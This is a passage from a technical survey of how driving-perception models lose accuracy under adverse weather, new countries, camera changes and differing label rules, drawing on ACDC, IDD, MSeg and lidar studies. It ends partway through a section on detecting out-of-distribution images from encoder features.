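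Labelling such images is difficult because people can't make out parts of them either. Annotators therefore first labelled only the pixels in the adverse image whose class was certain. They then used the matched clear image and the original video to fill gaps and correct mistakes. They left any pixels that were still unclear unlabelled, and these don't count in the score. Labelling took 3.3 hours per image on average, about twice as long as for Cityscapes. Ordinary labelling would have excluded many regions that the weather had made unreadable, making the scores look better than they should.

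A separate mask marks every pixel whose label changed between the two stages. Sakaridis and colleagues used it for a second score, which is higher when a model has low confidence on the marked pixels and high confidence on the rest. At night, DeepLabv3+ scores 59.2 with full confidence everywhere and 67.1 with confidence values taken from the true mask. In rain the same change adds only 1.5 points, so unreadable regions seem to matter far more at night. Using the network's own softmax values as its confidence lowered the score over all conditions from 70.0 to 67.8.

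### Results from the early tests

HRNet, a network that processes the image at high resolution throughout, was one of the strongest models on Cityscapes when ACDC appeared, with an mIoU of 80.4. The same trained model scored 35.3 on ACDC's adverse images. RefineNet, an older network also trained on Cityscapes, scored 43.7 on those images, even though it is less accurate than HRNet on Cityscapes.

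Sakaridis and colleagues suspected that HRNet had overfitted to Cityscapes. When they trained it on Cityscapes and ACDC together, it scored 81.2 on Cityscapes and 74.8 on ACDC, almost the same as the 75.0 it reached on ACDC after training on ACDC alone. They took this as confirmation. The result shows that the network could learn both kinds of image without losing accuracy on clear days. It is less clear that the original failure was overfitting, since a network that was never trained on images of a black sky may fail on one without having memorised anything.

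A small number of images from the missing conditions was enough to raise accuracy substantially. DeepLabv2, an older relative of DeepLabv3+, scored 38.0 on ACDC after training on Cityscapes, 47.1 after training on 100 labelled ACDC images, and 55.3 after training on all 1,600. The last score was higher than that of any model in the comparison that had been built for fog or night without ACDC's labels. At the time, labels from the right conditions improved accuracy more than a better network did, but this is no longer true with models from 2025 and 2026.

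### Night and the other three conditions

The cross-condition test compares the DeepLabv3+ models outside the conditions they were trained in. The last two columns show how well the night model does in each condition, and how well the model trained in that condition does at night.

| Condition | Cityscapes model | Model trained in this condition | Night model in this condition | This condition's model at night |
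|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 45.7 | 68.7 | 58.5 | 40.7 |
| Night | 25.0 | 59.2 | 59.2 | 59.2 |
| Rain | 50.0 | 73.5 | 55.6 | 46.0 |
| Snow | 42.0 | 70.5 | 49.6 | 38.0 |

A model trained on fog, rain or snow works fairly well in the other two. The rain model, for example, scores 65.2 in fog and 63.5 in snow. *LiDSeg* (2026), which trains a fast network on ACDC, also finds strong transfer among the three and calls them "channel-coherent", meaning roughly that they change the network's internal signals in similar ways. Night is the exception, and *LiDSeg*'s models reach only 54.9 to 56.0 there, even with ACDC's labels.

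The model trained on night images does better in fog, rain and snow than the models trained on those conditions do at night, and Sakaridis and colleagues conclude that what a network learns from night images generalises better. The content of the training images plausibly explains this. The fog recordings took place by day, and the rain and snow recordings presumably did too, since each recording had only one adverse condition. Their images therefore include no streets lit by lamps. Night images contain both well-lit patches that look almost ordinary and dim patches with as little contrast as fog.

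But part of the asymmetry arises because every model scores lower at night. A fairer comparison measures each model against the one trained for the condition being tested. In fog, the night model scores 10.2 points below the fog model, while at night the fog model scores 18.5 points below the night model. For snow, the two shortfalls are almost equal, at 20.9 and 21.2 points. For rain, the night model has the larger shortfall, at 17.9 points compared with 13.2 for the rain model. By this measure, night training transfers clearly better only for fog.

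The night model also beats the Cityscapes model in all three daytime conditions, by 12.8 points in fog. Its training images were taken in the dark, but on Swiss streets and with ACDC's camera.

### How much of the drop is due to weather

Moving a model from Cityscapes to ACDC changes the weather, the camera and the country at the same time, so HRNet's 45-point drop can't be attributed to weather alone. The extended version of ACDC allows a better estimate of weather's effect, because Sakaridis and colleagues labelled 1,503 of the matched clear images and tested models on 500 of them.

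DeepLabv2 trained on Cityscapes scores 65.1 on the Cityscapes validation images, 51.7 on ACDC's clear images and 38.0 on its adverse ones. Of the 27.1 points lost, 13.4 are lost between Cityscapes and ACDC's clear images, without any change in weather. Attributing the whole drop to weather would overstate its effect on this model by a factor of about two.

The same tests help separate two causes of failure in bad weather. The model may never have seen such images, or the images may contain less information. Training on ACDC removes much of the first problem but can't remove the second. The table includes a newer network based on SegFormer, a transformer design.

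| Network | Trained on | Clear ACDC images | Adverse ACDC images | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabv2 | Cityscapes | 51.7 | 38.0 | 13.7 |
| DeepLabv2 | ACDC, same kind as tested | 62.5 | 55.3 | 7.2 |
| SegFormer-based | Cityscapes | 68.4 | 56.8 | 11.6 |
| SegFormer-based | ACDC, same kind as tested | 72.4 | 67.8 | 4.6 |

Training on suitable images removes about half of the weather effect, and rather more for the newer network. This estimate is rough because the models for adverse weather had 1,600 training images and the clear-weather models had 800, which probably makes the remaining effect look smaller than it is.

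The sky shows the distinction best. At night, DeepLabv2 has an IoU for sky of 2.9 when trained on Cityscapes and 75.3 when trained on ACDC's night images, so the low score is mostly due to a lack of night training data rather than a lack of information in the images. For traffic lights, the Cityscapes-trained model scores 30.1 on the clear images and 33.0 on the adverse ones, so bad weather is not the main cause of its difficulty with Swiss traffic lights.

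ACDC's clear images are still an imperfect control. Sakaridis and colleagues mounted the camera in front of the windscreen for the clear and night recordings and behind it for fog, rain and snow, so the measured effect of weather includes drops and reflections on the glass. The clear drives also took place at different times from the drives they are compared with, and time of year alone made a difference within Cityscapes. Parked cars, pedestrians and the exact viewpoint differ between the two images in each pair.

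Gella and colleagues avoid most of these problems in their WeatherProof dataset by pairing clear and adverse images of the same scene from the same position, so that one set of labels fits both. The dataset has about 174,000 images with rain, snow and fog. A strong network fine-tuned on it typically lost more accuracy when rain or snow was combined with fog than with rain or snow alone. This is a reason to be careful with ACDC's four separate conditions, since real weather often mixes them. WeatherProof's pairs isolate the effect of weather better than ACDC's, but its ten classes, such as trees, buildings, road and stone, include no vehicles or people, so it can't be used to measure how well a model finds a cyclist in the rain.

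### Adaptation and large pretrained encoders

Researchers have tried to close the gap without labelling more images. One approach, unsupervised domain adaptation, trains a network on labelled Cityscapes images and unlabelled ACDC images. Usually a slowly changing copy of the network, called the teacher, labels the ACDC images. The network then trains on those labels, with less weight on those where the teacher's confidence is low. If the teacher labels snowy sidewalk as road, the network trains on that error.

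Li and colleagues try to limit this damage by cutting each image into an eight-by-eight grid. For background classes such as road and sky, they replace pixels in patches where the teacher is not confident with pixels of the same class from patches where it is, and train the network to give the same labels as before. Their model reaches 75.7 on the ACDC test images. The earlier method in *Heuristic Self-Paced Learning for Domain Adaptive Semantic Segmentation under Adverse Conditions* (2026) reached 72.9 with an older network.

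Much of the progress comes from the encoder, the part of a network that turns an image into features. Li and colleagues use DINOv3, which learned from a very large collection of unlabeled web images. The method they build on, MIC, scored 70.4 with its original encoder and scores about 74 with DINOv3. Their own mixing step adds between 1.3 and 2.0 points. Their model still labels sky poorly, with an IoU of 77.4, whereas DeepLabv2 trained on ACDC's labels reached 92.5. They suspect the cause is severe night scenes, where sky and vegetation are hard to tell apart.

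The other approach, domain generalisation, uses no ACDC images in training, so it is a closer test of what a dataset like Cityscapes can support. *Mamba as a Bridge* (2025) reports results by condition for two such methods, Rein and SET, both of which adapt DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3. The HRNet rows come from Sakaridis and colleagues, and the averages are simple means of the four columns.

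| Model | Labelled training images | Fog | Night | Rain | Snow | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRNet | Cityscapes | 38.4 | 20.6 | 44.8 | 35.1 | 34.7 |
| Rein, DINOv2 | Cityscapes | 79.5 | 55.9 | 72.5 | 70.6 | 69.6 |
| SET, DINOv2 | Cityscapes | 80.1 | 57.3 | 74.8 | 73.7 | 71.5 |
| HRNet | ACDC | 74.7 | 65.3 | 77.7 | 76.3 | 73.5 |

The average has doubled with the same labelled dataset. In fog, the newer models exceed the HRNet that was trained on ACDC's labels, though the comparison is loose because the two papers may have used different test images. They still trail it at night, when SET scores 22.8 points lower than in fog. *Mamba as a Bridge* proposes a method that beats SET by 3.8 points in rain. *Stronger, Steadier & Superior* (2025), which adds depth estimates, reports gains over Rein of 4.5 points at night and 4.8 in snow, but only 1.7 in fog.

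HyperAI's leaderboard *Domain Adaptation On Cityscapes To Acdc* lists higher totals, 78.8 for a method called SoMA and 77.6 for Rein. The figure for Rein is eight points above its average in the table. Pooling all the images before computing the score could explain some of that gap, but pooling adds only 1.5 points for HRNet trained on ACDC. Differences in the test images or the training setup probably explain the rest, so the two figures for Rein shouldn't be compared directly.

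Small networks have gained much less. *Semantic Prism* (2026) tests several compact models on ACDC's validation images at reduced resolution. The models were trained on Cityscapes without further adaptation, and most score between 46 and 50. The accuracy of a vehicle with limited computing power may therefore still be close to the older results.

ViT-Adapter, the best of the networks that Sakaridis and colleagues trained on ACDC's labels, scores 78.4 on ACDC and 85.2 on Cityscapes. Li and colleagues' model comes within 2.7 points of that ACDC score without using any of those labels, and the leaderboard's best entry is slightly above it. Lacking labelled bad-weather images now lowers accuracy very little, at least for large networks and averaged over the four conditions. Missing labels don't explain the 6.8-point difference between ViT-Adapter's two scores, because that network had the labels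 and still did worse in bad weather.

The models in these results that are described as "trained on Cityscapes" have learned from more than Cityscapes. Cityscapes supplies the labels, but the encoder has already learned from a huge number of other images, some presumably taken in fog or at night. Li and colleagues expect such collections to contain far fewer images of bad weather than of good. Even so, an image can be outside the range of Cityscapes without being new to the model, so the conditions listed for Cityscapes describe only part of what the model has seen.

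Some of the differences in accuracy between conditions may come from the scale at which weather alters an image. In *Spectral Invariant Fusion and Refinement for Domain Generalized Semantic Segmentation*, Bai, Zhuge and colleagues (2026) associate changes in light and weather mainly with low spatial frequencies, the broad and smooth variations in an image, and adjust the network's features accordingly. Raindrops and snowflakes are fine detail, which corresponds to high frequencies. *Domain Generalization through Attenuation of Domain-Specific Information* (2025) reports that its method did badly in rain and snow and suggests that high frequencies may be the cause, but does not test this explanation.

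### Synthetic fog and rain

Developers can also add weather to images they already have. *Implicit Non-Causal Factors are Out via Dataset Splitting* (2026) describes how Foggy Cityscapes applies a physical fog model to the original Cityscapes images, using a depth map to get each pixel's distance. The labels and split stay the same. Rain Cityscapes adds rain streaks and haze. In *Structuring a Training Strategy to Robustify Perception Models with Realistic Image Augmentations*, a technical report from the company neurocat, Hammam, Sreedhar and colleagues (2024) use segmentation maps to place reflections on wet roads.

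Adding fog to existing images makes a better controlled experiment than ACDC. The street, camera and traffic stay the same, so any loss of accuracy comes from the fog. A team can also lower the visibility step by step to see when the model begins to miss pedestrians, which ACDC's intense conditions don't allow.

The result may not hold in real fog. The formula for uniform fog leaves out patches of thicker fog, halos around headlights and the film of water on the windscreen, and errors in the depth map put fog in the wrong places. Simulating rain with streaks and haze similarly leaves out the wet road, which is a large part of how rain changes a street.

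Object detection scores on synthetic weather reveal little about accuracy in real weather. Detectors are usually judged by average precision, which is higher when a detector finds more objects with fewer false alarms. On the synthetic fog of Foggy Cityscapes, *Bridge* (2026) reports 52.8 for a detector with a DINOv2 encoder and 58.2 for its own improved version. On ACDC's real fog, Sakaridis and colleagues measured 19.7 for Faster R-CNN, an older detector, when it was trained on Cityscapes, and only 28.9 when it was trained on ACDC's own fog images. These detectors differ too much for the gap in scores to measure how realistic the synthetic fog is. But Sakaridis and colleagues also tested four adaptation methods with Faster R-CNN on ACDC, using settings designed for Foggy Cityscapes, and two of them scored slightly below the detector without adaptation.

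Segmentation results allow a more direct comparison. SFSU, trained on the synthetic fog of Foggy Cityscapes, scores 45.6 in ACDC's real fog, slightly below the 46.4 of RefineNet, which was trained on the original clear images. CMAda, trained on both synthetic fog and real foggy images from Zurich, scores 51.2. But DMAda and GCMA, which were adapted to real night images instead of fog, score 50.7 and 52.4 on the same test. Some of CMAda's gain may therefore come from training on real images of Swiss streets, whatever the weather.

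## What changes in place, traffic and camera do to accuracy

DeepLabv2 scored 13.4 points lower on ACDC's clear images, which have no fog or darkness, than on Cityscapes. Those images come from a different country and camera, and they show different traffic. Here, an image counts as in-distribution if its place, traffic and camera match those of the training dataset.

At least five things can change when a model moves to a new city or dataset. The table lists an experiment that would isolate each one.

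| Change | Experiment that isolates it |
|---|---|
| Road layout and buildings | Train in some districts and test in others, with the same sensors, labelling rules and mix of traffic |
| Kinds and sizes of vehicles | Change only the vehicles in the data, or correct only their size in the predictions |
| Traffic density and behaviour | Replay the same street with more or fewer road users, or with different driving habits |
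| Camera and mounting | Record or render the same scenes from several camera positions |
| Labelling rules | Train on the same images with two sets of labels |

Most tests change several conditions at once. For example, *CityGen* (2026) proposes training on all the Singapore scenes in nuScenes and testing on all the Boston ones. This keeps the dataset the same but changes the buildings, the vehicles and the side of the road people drive on.

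### Car sizes in Germany and the United States

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Train in Germany, Test in The USA*, trained detectors on each of five datasets and tested them on the other four. The datasets were nuScenes; the Waymo Open Dataset; KITTI, from Germany; Argoverse, from Miami and Pittsburgh; and Lyft's dataset, from Palo Alto. The detectors use lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, to draw a three-dimensional box around each car. A car counts as found only if the IoU of the predicted and true boxes, calculated from their volumes, is above 0.7.

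The table shows average precision for cars up to 70 metres away that are at most slightly hidden.

| Training | Tested on Waymo | Tested on KITTI |
|---|---|---|
| The other dataset only | 12.3 | 13.2 |
| The other dataset, with its cars resized | 49.4 | 47.1 |
| The other dataset, plus ten labelled scenes from the tested one | 55.3 | 51.8 |
| The tested dataset | 67.9 | 68.9 |

The detectors mostly found the cars but gave them the wrong size. When Wang and colleagues lowered the required IoU below 0.4 on KITTI, models trained on the other datasets did about as well as models trained on KITTI. Under the stricter threshold, even a perfectly placed box that is 12% too small in length, width and height counts as a miss, because its IoU is 0.88³, or 0.68.

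Cars in KITTI are smaller than those in the American datasets. The sensor captures only the near side of a car, so a detector has to infer the full size and tends to predict the sizes it learned in training. To measure the effect, the researchers replaced the predicted size of each detected car with the true one and left its predicted position and direction unchanged. The score of the detector trained on KITTI rose from 12.3 to 63.0 on Waymo.

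That correction needs the true size of every car, but a more practical version, shown in the table's second row, needs only the difference in average car size between the two places. Wang and colleagues adjusted the boxes and laser points of cars in the training scenes by that difference, then trained the detector further on the altered scenes. This closed two thirds of the gap on Waymo and about 60% on KITTI. The averages came from the datasets, but a developer could get them from vehicle registrations or sales figures.

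Adding the average difference in car size directly to the finished predictions failed, with scores of 13.1 on Waymo and 3.7 on KITTI. Wang and colleagues explain that the detector already adjusts its predictions slightly to the cars it sees, so adding the full difference can overcorrect them. Eskandar (2024), in *An Empirical Study of the Generalization Ability of Lidar 3D*, adjusted sizes without retraining by changing the template boxes a detector starts from. Across nine detectors, this adjustment was crucial for moving between locations.

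Car size explains only part of the gap. Correcting for it recovered only about a quarter of the gap when a detector trained on Argoverse was tested on KITTI, but nearly three quarters when one trained on KITTI was tested on Argoverse. Sensor quality also complicates the comparison. The detector trained on nuScenes scores 30.8 on Waymo but 21.2 on nuScenes itself, whose lidar records far fewer points per car. Comparing only those two scores would make the detector seem to improve on an unfamiliar dataset. A better reference is a detector trained on the tested dataset, which for Waymo scores 67.9.

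These results also can't predict a change in mIoU, because a segmentation model doesn't estimate a car's length in metres. It could label every pixel of an American pickup correctly without doing so.

### From San Francisco to the suburbs

The Waymo Open Dataset allows a comparison between places in one country, with the same sensor design and labelling rules. In *Scalability in Perception for Autonomous Driving*, Sun, Kretzschmar and colleagues (2019) trained lidar detectors on data from San Francisco, suburban data from Phoenix and Mountain View, or both. They scored the detectors by average precision, weighted by how accurately each detector predicted the direction objects faced.

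| Objects and test area | Trained in San Francisco | Trained in suburbs | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles, San Francisco | 49.2 | 42.5 | 50.3 |
| Vehicles, suburbs | 36.7 | 44.0 | 45.3 |
| Pedestrians, San Francisco | 47.6 | 29.7 | 46.0 |
| Pedestrians, suburbs | 19.9 | 20.6 | 25.7 |

For vehicles, training in one area and testing in the other lowers accuracy by about seven points, whichever area is used for training. (The paper's text gives slightly larger losses than its table.) Most of the suburban scenes come from Phoenix, which is in a different state from the other two cities, but all three are in the same country, so a gap of this kind can occur within one country.

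A pedestrian detector trained in San Francisco does almost as well in the suburbs as one trained there, but the suburban detector loses 17.9 points in San Francisco. Sun and colleagues suspect that the suburban detector was trained on too few examples. The suburban training set has about 210,000 pedestrian labels and San Francisco's has two million, although the two have similar numbers of scenes. Training on a subset of the San Francisco data with equally few pedestrian labels would have tested this explanation.

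This comparison comes closest to testing the effect of traffic density, but no study cited here isolates it. The suburbs have fewer pedestrians per scene, but also wider streets and different buildings. Density can change a score even when the detector performs the same. Suppose a detector finds 80% of pedestrians and raises one false alarm per scene. With ten pedestrians in a scene, an average of 8 of its 9 detections are correct (89%), but with one pedestrian, only 0.8 of 1.8 are (44%). This may partly explain the low pedestrian scores in the suburbs. The effect of traffic behaviour is just as hard to isolate, because how people cross the road depends on the crossings.

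### What Indian roads add

The Indian Driving Dataset (IDD) differs from Cityscapes in its road users and the shape of its roads. Varma, Subramanian and colleagues (2018) labelled 10,004 images from 182 drives in and around Bangalore and Hyderabad. Their labels include auto-rickshaws, animals, billboards and kerbs, none of which is a scored class in Cityscapes. Familiar classes also look different, with motorcycles often carrying several people, cars showing more wear, and pedestrians crossing wherever they like.

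Road edges needed new labels too. A Cityscapes street usually ends at a kerb, a barrier or a sidewalk, while an Indian road may fade into mud that a car can still drive on. Varma and colleagues therefore separate the road from "drivable fallback", flat ground that a car can drive on but not safely, and from "non-drivable fallback". Models trained on Cityscapes often label the ground beside the road as road, so a planner using their output could steer the car onto it.

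To compare the datasets on matching labels, the researchers trained the same network on each one and scored it on 16 shared classes. Their annotators had first practised on Cityscapes images until they agreed with more than 95% of the original labels, which limits differences in labelling. The table gives IoU (%) for some of the classes.

| Class | Cityscapes model on Cityscapes | IDD model on Cityscapes | IDD model on IDD | Cityscapes model on IDD |
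|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 98 | 81 | 92 | 72 |
| Sidewalk | 84 | 26 | 68 | 22 |
| Person | 81 | 74 | 73 | 30 |
| Car | 94 | 85 | 89 | 58 |
| Truck | 56 | 16 | 79 | 30 |
| Building | 92 | 77 | 75 | 32 |
| Mean of all 16 | 76 | 49 | 70 | 34 |

The model trained on Cityscapes scores 36 points lower in India than the model trained on IDD, and the IDD model scores 27 points lower in Germany than the Cityscapes model. The wider range of people and cars in IDD seems to help, because the IDD model does almost as well on German pedestrians as the Cityscapes model. IDD also has twice as many finely labelled images, which may be part of the reason.

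Models recognise sidewalks poorly in both directions of transfer between Indian and German streets. This is consistent with the difference in road edges, though IDD's separate class for kerbs may also contribute. Trucks also transfer badly, and training on many Indian trucks evidently did little to help the model recognise German ones.

### The same images under different label rules

Datasets can define their classes differently. One dataset's "person" class includes cyclists, while another has separate classes for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. A model trained on the first loses points on the second even if it finds everyone in the image.

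Lambert, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *MSeg*, measured such effects while combining seven datasets of streets, rooms and everyday objects. A simple merger gave them more than 300 classes with conflicting definitions. They reduced these to 194 and had people reassign 221,323 labelled regions. On CamVid, a British driving dataset not used in training, a network scored 56.3 when trained on the simple merger and 82.0 when trained on the same images with the unified class list.

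Part of that gain comes from the scoring, because under the simple merger a prediction counted only if its class had exactly the same name as the test class. The reassigned labels are a better test of what the network learned, and they changed accuracy much less, by +1.3 points on CamVid, +1.5 on KITTI and −0.7 on WildDash, a collection of hazardous road scenes.

The choice of classes can still change which model scores higher. In a 2020 competition, Lambert and colleagues' model scored 34.2 on 65 classes of Mapillary Vistas, and a rival called SwiftNet scored 40.4. Their model had no separate outputs for 19 of those classes and scored zero on each. On the other 46 classes, with the same images and models, it scored 48.3 and SwiftNet scored 43.5.

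### Moving the camera

In *Understanding Cross-Rig Generalization in Automotive Perception*, Bader, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026) replayed identical traffic in a simulator and changed only the cameras. They used 14 rigs (sets of cameras with fixed positions, directions and fields of view) on vehicles including an SUV, a sports car and a fire engine. They tested how well four camera-based detectors located objects in 3D, and compared each result with that of a model trained on the tested rig.

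One pair of rigs had eight cameras in the same positions, with a 65° field of view on one rig and 90° on the other. Three of the four detectors failed almost completely when tested on a field of view they had not been trained on. No one could have predicted this from a written description of the scene.

The detectors were weak even on their own rigs, with average scores between 0.09 and 0.16 out of 1. The simulation also left out lens distortion and differences in colour. The losses may therefore differ in size on a production system, but the design rules out changes in place or traffic as their cause.

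Bader and colleagues conclude that camera position matters most, because it has the largest weight in a formula they fitted to predict the losses. But the weights aren't directly comparable, because position is measured in metres and field of view in degrees. For one detector, BEVDet, widening the view by 25° changes the formula's result about as much as moving the camera by 2.3 metres. Dropping the field-of-view term lowered the correlation between predicted and actual difficulty from 0.72 to 0.33, while dropping the position term barely changed it. For BEVDet, at least, field of view looks more important than the paper suggests.

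Moving a camera can also reduce accuracy by changing the position values given to the model. *Towards Viewpoint-Robust End-to-End Autonomous Driving with 3D Foundation Model Priors* (2026) tested a driving model on images altered to simulate a camera moved by one metre. It then gave the model the same images with the old camera position, and concluded that the unfamiliar position values caused most of the drop in performance. A segmentation model that receives only an image has no such input, so it may tolerate a new mounting better, but neither experiment measured segmentation.

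### Streets that the model remembers

A test can overstate a model's accuracy if the model was trained on the same streets. In *Don't Test Where You Trained*, Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026) found that 89.6% of the test scenes in NAVSIM, a benchmark for driving models, lie within four metres of a training scene. They made a new split with training and test scenes in separate areas, then compared models trained on each split using 7,941 scenes that were in neither training set.

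In the original split, training drives often passed the same places as the test drives. Models trained on that split scored 3.4 to 6.1 points higher, out of 100, on a measure of how safe and efficient the planned path is. A baseline model without sensors gained only 1.5 points. Almost all of the advantage came from places that a training drive had passed. For the DiffusionDrive planner, the advantage was 6.9 points at those places and 0.7 elsewhere.

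The models' maps are more direct evidence of memorization. With the original split, DiffusionDrive predicted roads hidden from its cameras almost as well as visible ones (IoU of 0.65 versus 0.66). With the new split, IoU fell to 0.48 for hidden roads and 0.54 for visible ones. On nuScenes, separating the training and test areas cut another model's mapping accuracy by 59%.

A model's accuracy can therefore drop in a new city both because the streets look unfamiliar and because it can't rely on streets it remembers. When Poh and colleagues removed Pittsburgh from training, two planners lost about 11 points there and less than one point in the other cities. Their experiment can't show how much of this came from Pittsburgh's appearance. An earlier study that they cite found no drop when another planner was trained without Pittsburgh, but it used partly re-rendered scenes, where memory may help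 less. Cityscapes avoids the problem of remembered streets by splitting its data by city.

### Transfer between countries

Recent tests between countries often measure planning or prediction, with perception as one step. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) trained a model on data from Boston alone. The model's planned path was off by an average of 0.61 metres in Boston and 1.06 to 1.32 metres in three districts of Singapore. The collision rate rose from 0.01% in Boston to between 0.10% and 0.51% in the Singapore districts, so the districts differ widely even though they share the same traffic laws.

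In *ScenePilot-4K*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) gathered video from 63 countries and regions and trained a vision-language model on the Chinese part. The model identified the types of nearby road users with 83% to 84% accuracy in Europe, in the United States, in Japan and Korea, and in the remaining countries. This suggests that recognising common road users transfers well, but the researchers report no score for China for comparison. Other AI models produced most of the labels, so any errors they share with the tested model would go unnoticed.

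The paper reports that planning suffered most, but the evidence for a general fall in planning is weak. The China-trained model chose driving actions with an accuracy of 12% to 13%, compared with 30% for a similar model trained and tested on the whole collection. However, its overall planning scores were higher, at 57 to 63 compared with 51.

### Whether wider training data removes the gap

Lambert and colleagues' results can be used to compare narrow and wide training sets for segmentation. All scores below are mIoU for the same network. BDD100K and Cityscapes share a class list, and none of the models' training data came from KITTI or WildDash.

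| Training data | BDD100K | Cityscapes | KITTI | WildDash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 44.1 | 77.5 | 57.6 | 30.1 |
| BDD100K | 63.4 | 58.1 | 54.5 | 52.2 |
| IDD | 42.4 | 48.0 | 51.0 | 41.2 |
| Mapillary Vistas | 59.3 | 71.9 | 67.7 | 55.4 |
| All seven MSeg datasets | 68.5 | 80.4 | 67.0 | 62.0 |

A network trained on Vistas, which has images from six continents, scores within 4.1 points of the local model on BDD100K and within 5.6 on Cityscapes. Training on this wider data therefore removes most of the gap on a new dataset. Adding the new dataset to the training mixture removes the rest, and the combined model beats both local models.

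The countries may account for only part of the gain. Vistas also has more images in this comparison, 20,000 to Cityscapes' 3,475, and its contributors used many kinds of camera. *Beyond Features* (2025), a paper on predicting road users' movements, illustrates how much the amount of data can matter. Its model trained only on Stuttgart data usually did better in Sunnyvale, California, than the model trained on the smaller Sunnyvale set. Training on both sets gave the best results in each place.

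*Geometry-Grounded Unified 3D Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2026) also reports better object detection across benchmarks after joint training on several driving datasets. In Sun and colleagues' test, however, adding suburban training data slightly reduced accuracy for pedestrians in San Francisco. Bader and colleagues trained a detector on six rigs, keeping the total amount of data unchanged, and it still scored 38%, 71% and 48% lower on three unseen rigs than models trained on those rigs. None of these studies trains a camera model on many countries and tests it on one left out, with the same camera and labels, so the effect of geographic variety alone remains unknown.

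Large pretrained networks may also reduce the need for local labels. *Leveraging Depth and Language for Open-Vocabulary Domain-Generalized Semantic Segmentation* (2025) reports an mIoU of 66.7 on BDD100K for a model trained on Cityscapes, above the 63.4 that Lambert and colleagues' older network reached after training on BDD100K itself. The gap may remain, because the newer model might score even higher with BDD100K's labels.

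### How much a border tells a developer

These results support an argument that geography is a poor proxy for the images a model receives. Cityscapes and KITTI are both German, yet the network trained on Vistas scores ten points higher on KITTI than the one trained on Cityscapes. Cordts and colleagues found differences of less than 1.5 points between regions, while a move between San Francisco and the suburban areas of Phoenix and Mountain View, all in one country, lowered accuracy by about seven points. A wider lens on the same car in the same street lowered accuracy more than either change of location. On this view, a developer should describe the streets, traffic and camera instead of counting countries.

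However, some of what appears in driving images does depend on the country. Traffic law determines the signs, the road markings and which side of the road people drive on, and a country's car market determines which vehicles are common. Wang and colleagues' size correction works because the average car differs between Germany and the United States. Auto-rickshaws are ordinary traffic in Bangalore, but Cityscapes has no class for them. *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving* (2026) accounts for regional differences by removing a test region from every training source, since signs from that region could otherwise enter through another dataset.

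Each argument holds for different parts of the image. Crossing a border is a good reason to check signs, markings and vehicle types, which a team can look up before recording anything. But it is a poor guide to how buildings, crowds or a new camera will affect accuracy, since these can also change within one country. An ODD that names Germany therefore determines which signs the model must recognise, but a developer who moves the camera from a car to a lorry needs new tests even on the streets where the training data was recorded.

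## Detecting unfamiliar scenes from image features

A list of normal weather, places and traffic would miss a change to a wider lens, which can make a detector fail. A monitor that compares each new camera image with the training images doesn't need such a list. It uses the dataset as its definition of normal and counts an image as in-distribution if it resembles the training images closely enough. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023), in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, observe that developers of complex systems often write down only part of the operational design domain (ODD) and leave the rest implicit in the dataset.

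### From an image to a vector

Keser and colleagues compare images using a pretrained encoder, a network that turns an image into a feature vector, which in their main results is a list of 512 to 1,536 numbers. Images with similar content tend to get similar vectors even when their pixels differ. Comparing pixels directly is of little use because two photographs of the same street taken a second apart differ at almost every pixel.

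An encoder converts the 2,975 Cityscapes training images into vectors, and a statistical model is fitted to those vectors. For each new image, the encoder computes a vector f, from which the model calculates an in-distribution score. The monitor doesn't use the segmentation network, which helps when a supplier keeps the network's internals secret.

The comparison covers 19 encoders from four families:

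- CLIP learned to match 400 million web images with their captions.
- DINO learned from unlabelled photographs, by producing similar vectors for different views of the same image.
- DINOv2 extends DINO's method and learned from 142 million images.
- Grounding DINO learned to find objects that a text describes. Despite its name, it is not a version of the other two.

### Scoring a new image

The simplest score is the average cosine similarity between f and the training vectors f₁ to fₙ:

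c(x) = (1/n) Σ cos(f, fᵢ), where cos(f, fᵢ) = f · fᵢ / (‖f‖ ‖fᵢ‖).

The average cosine similarity between f and the training vectors ranges from −1 to 1 and depends only on the directions of the vectors. Keser and colleagues consider it too slow for real-time use because it compares every new image with all the training images. They therefore also test the similarity between f and the mean training vector. However, a developer could make the slow version just as fast by scaling every training vector to length one and averaging the results in advance. The dot product of this average and f, also scaled to length one, gives exactly the same score.

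Nitsch, Itkina and colleagues had already used cosine similarity with an object classifier in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Automotive Perception* (2020). They compared each object with the average for the class the network predicted, to catch cases such as a deer that the network confidently labels a car.

Average similarity to the training images can be misleading when those images form separate groups. Suppose half of them have the vector (1, 0) and half have (0, 1). Each training image then has an average cosine similarity of 0.5 to the set, while a new image with the vector (1, 1) scores higher, at 0.71, even though it belongs to neither group.

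A *one-class support vector machine* draws a boundary around most of the training vectors. A function φ maps each vector into a space with more dimensions, where the method looks for a plane that separates the training images from the origin by as wide a margin as possible. It minimises

½‖w‖² + (1/νn) Σ ξᵢ − ρ, subject to w · φ(fᵢ) ≥ ρ − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0.

Here w sets the plane's direction, ρ sets its offset, and ξᵢ measures how far training image i falls on the wrong side. A new image's score is w · φ(f) − ρ. The setting ν limits the share of training images outside the boundary, so with ν = 0.1, at most 297 of the 2,975 fall outside.

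A *Gaussian mixture model* can represent several groups. It describes the density of the training vectors as a weighted sum of K bell-shaped clouds,

p(f) = Σ πₖ N(f | μₖ, Σₖ),

where πₖ is the weight of cloud k, μₖ is its centre, and the covariance matrix Σₖ gives its width in every direction. The score is log p(f). With a single cloud it depends only on the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far f is from the centre relative to the spread of the data in that direction.

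Keser and colleagues choose K with the Akaike information criterion, which rewards a good fit and penalises extra parameters. A single cloud for vectors of 1,024 numbers has 525,824 parameters, estimated from 2,975 images. Three clouds of equal size would have about 990 vectors each, fewer than the number of dimensions. The data in each cloud would then have no spread in some directions, and even a tiny deviation in those directions would look extreme unless the software added a minimum width.

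A *normalizing flow* is more flexible. It learns an invertible function g that turns the training vectors into something close to a standard normal distribution. The density of a new vector is then

log p(f) = log N(g(f) | 0, I) + log |det J(f)|,

where J is the matrix of g's derivatives and the last term corrects for stretching. Keser and colleagues build g from steps that split the vector into halves a and b, leave a unchanged, and replace b with

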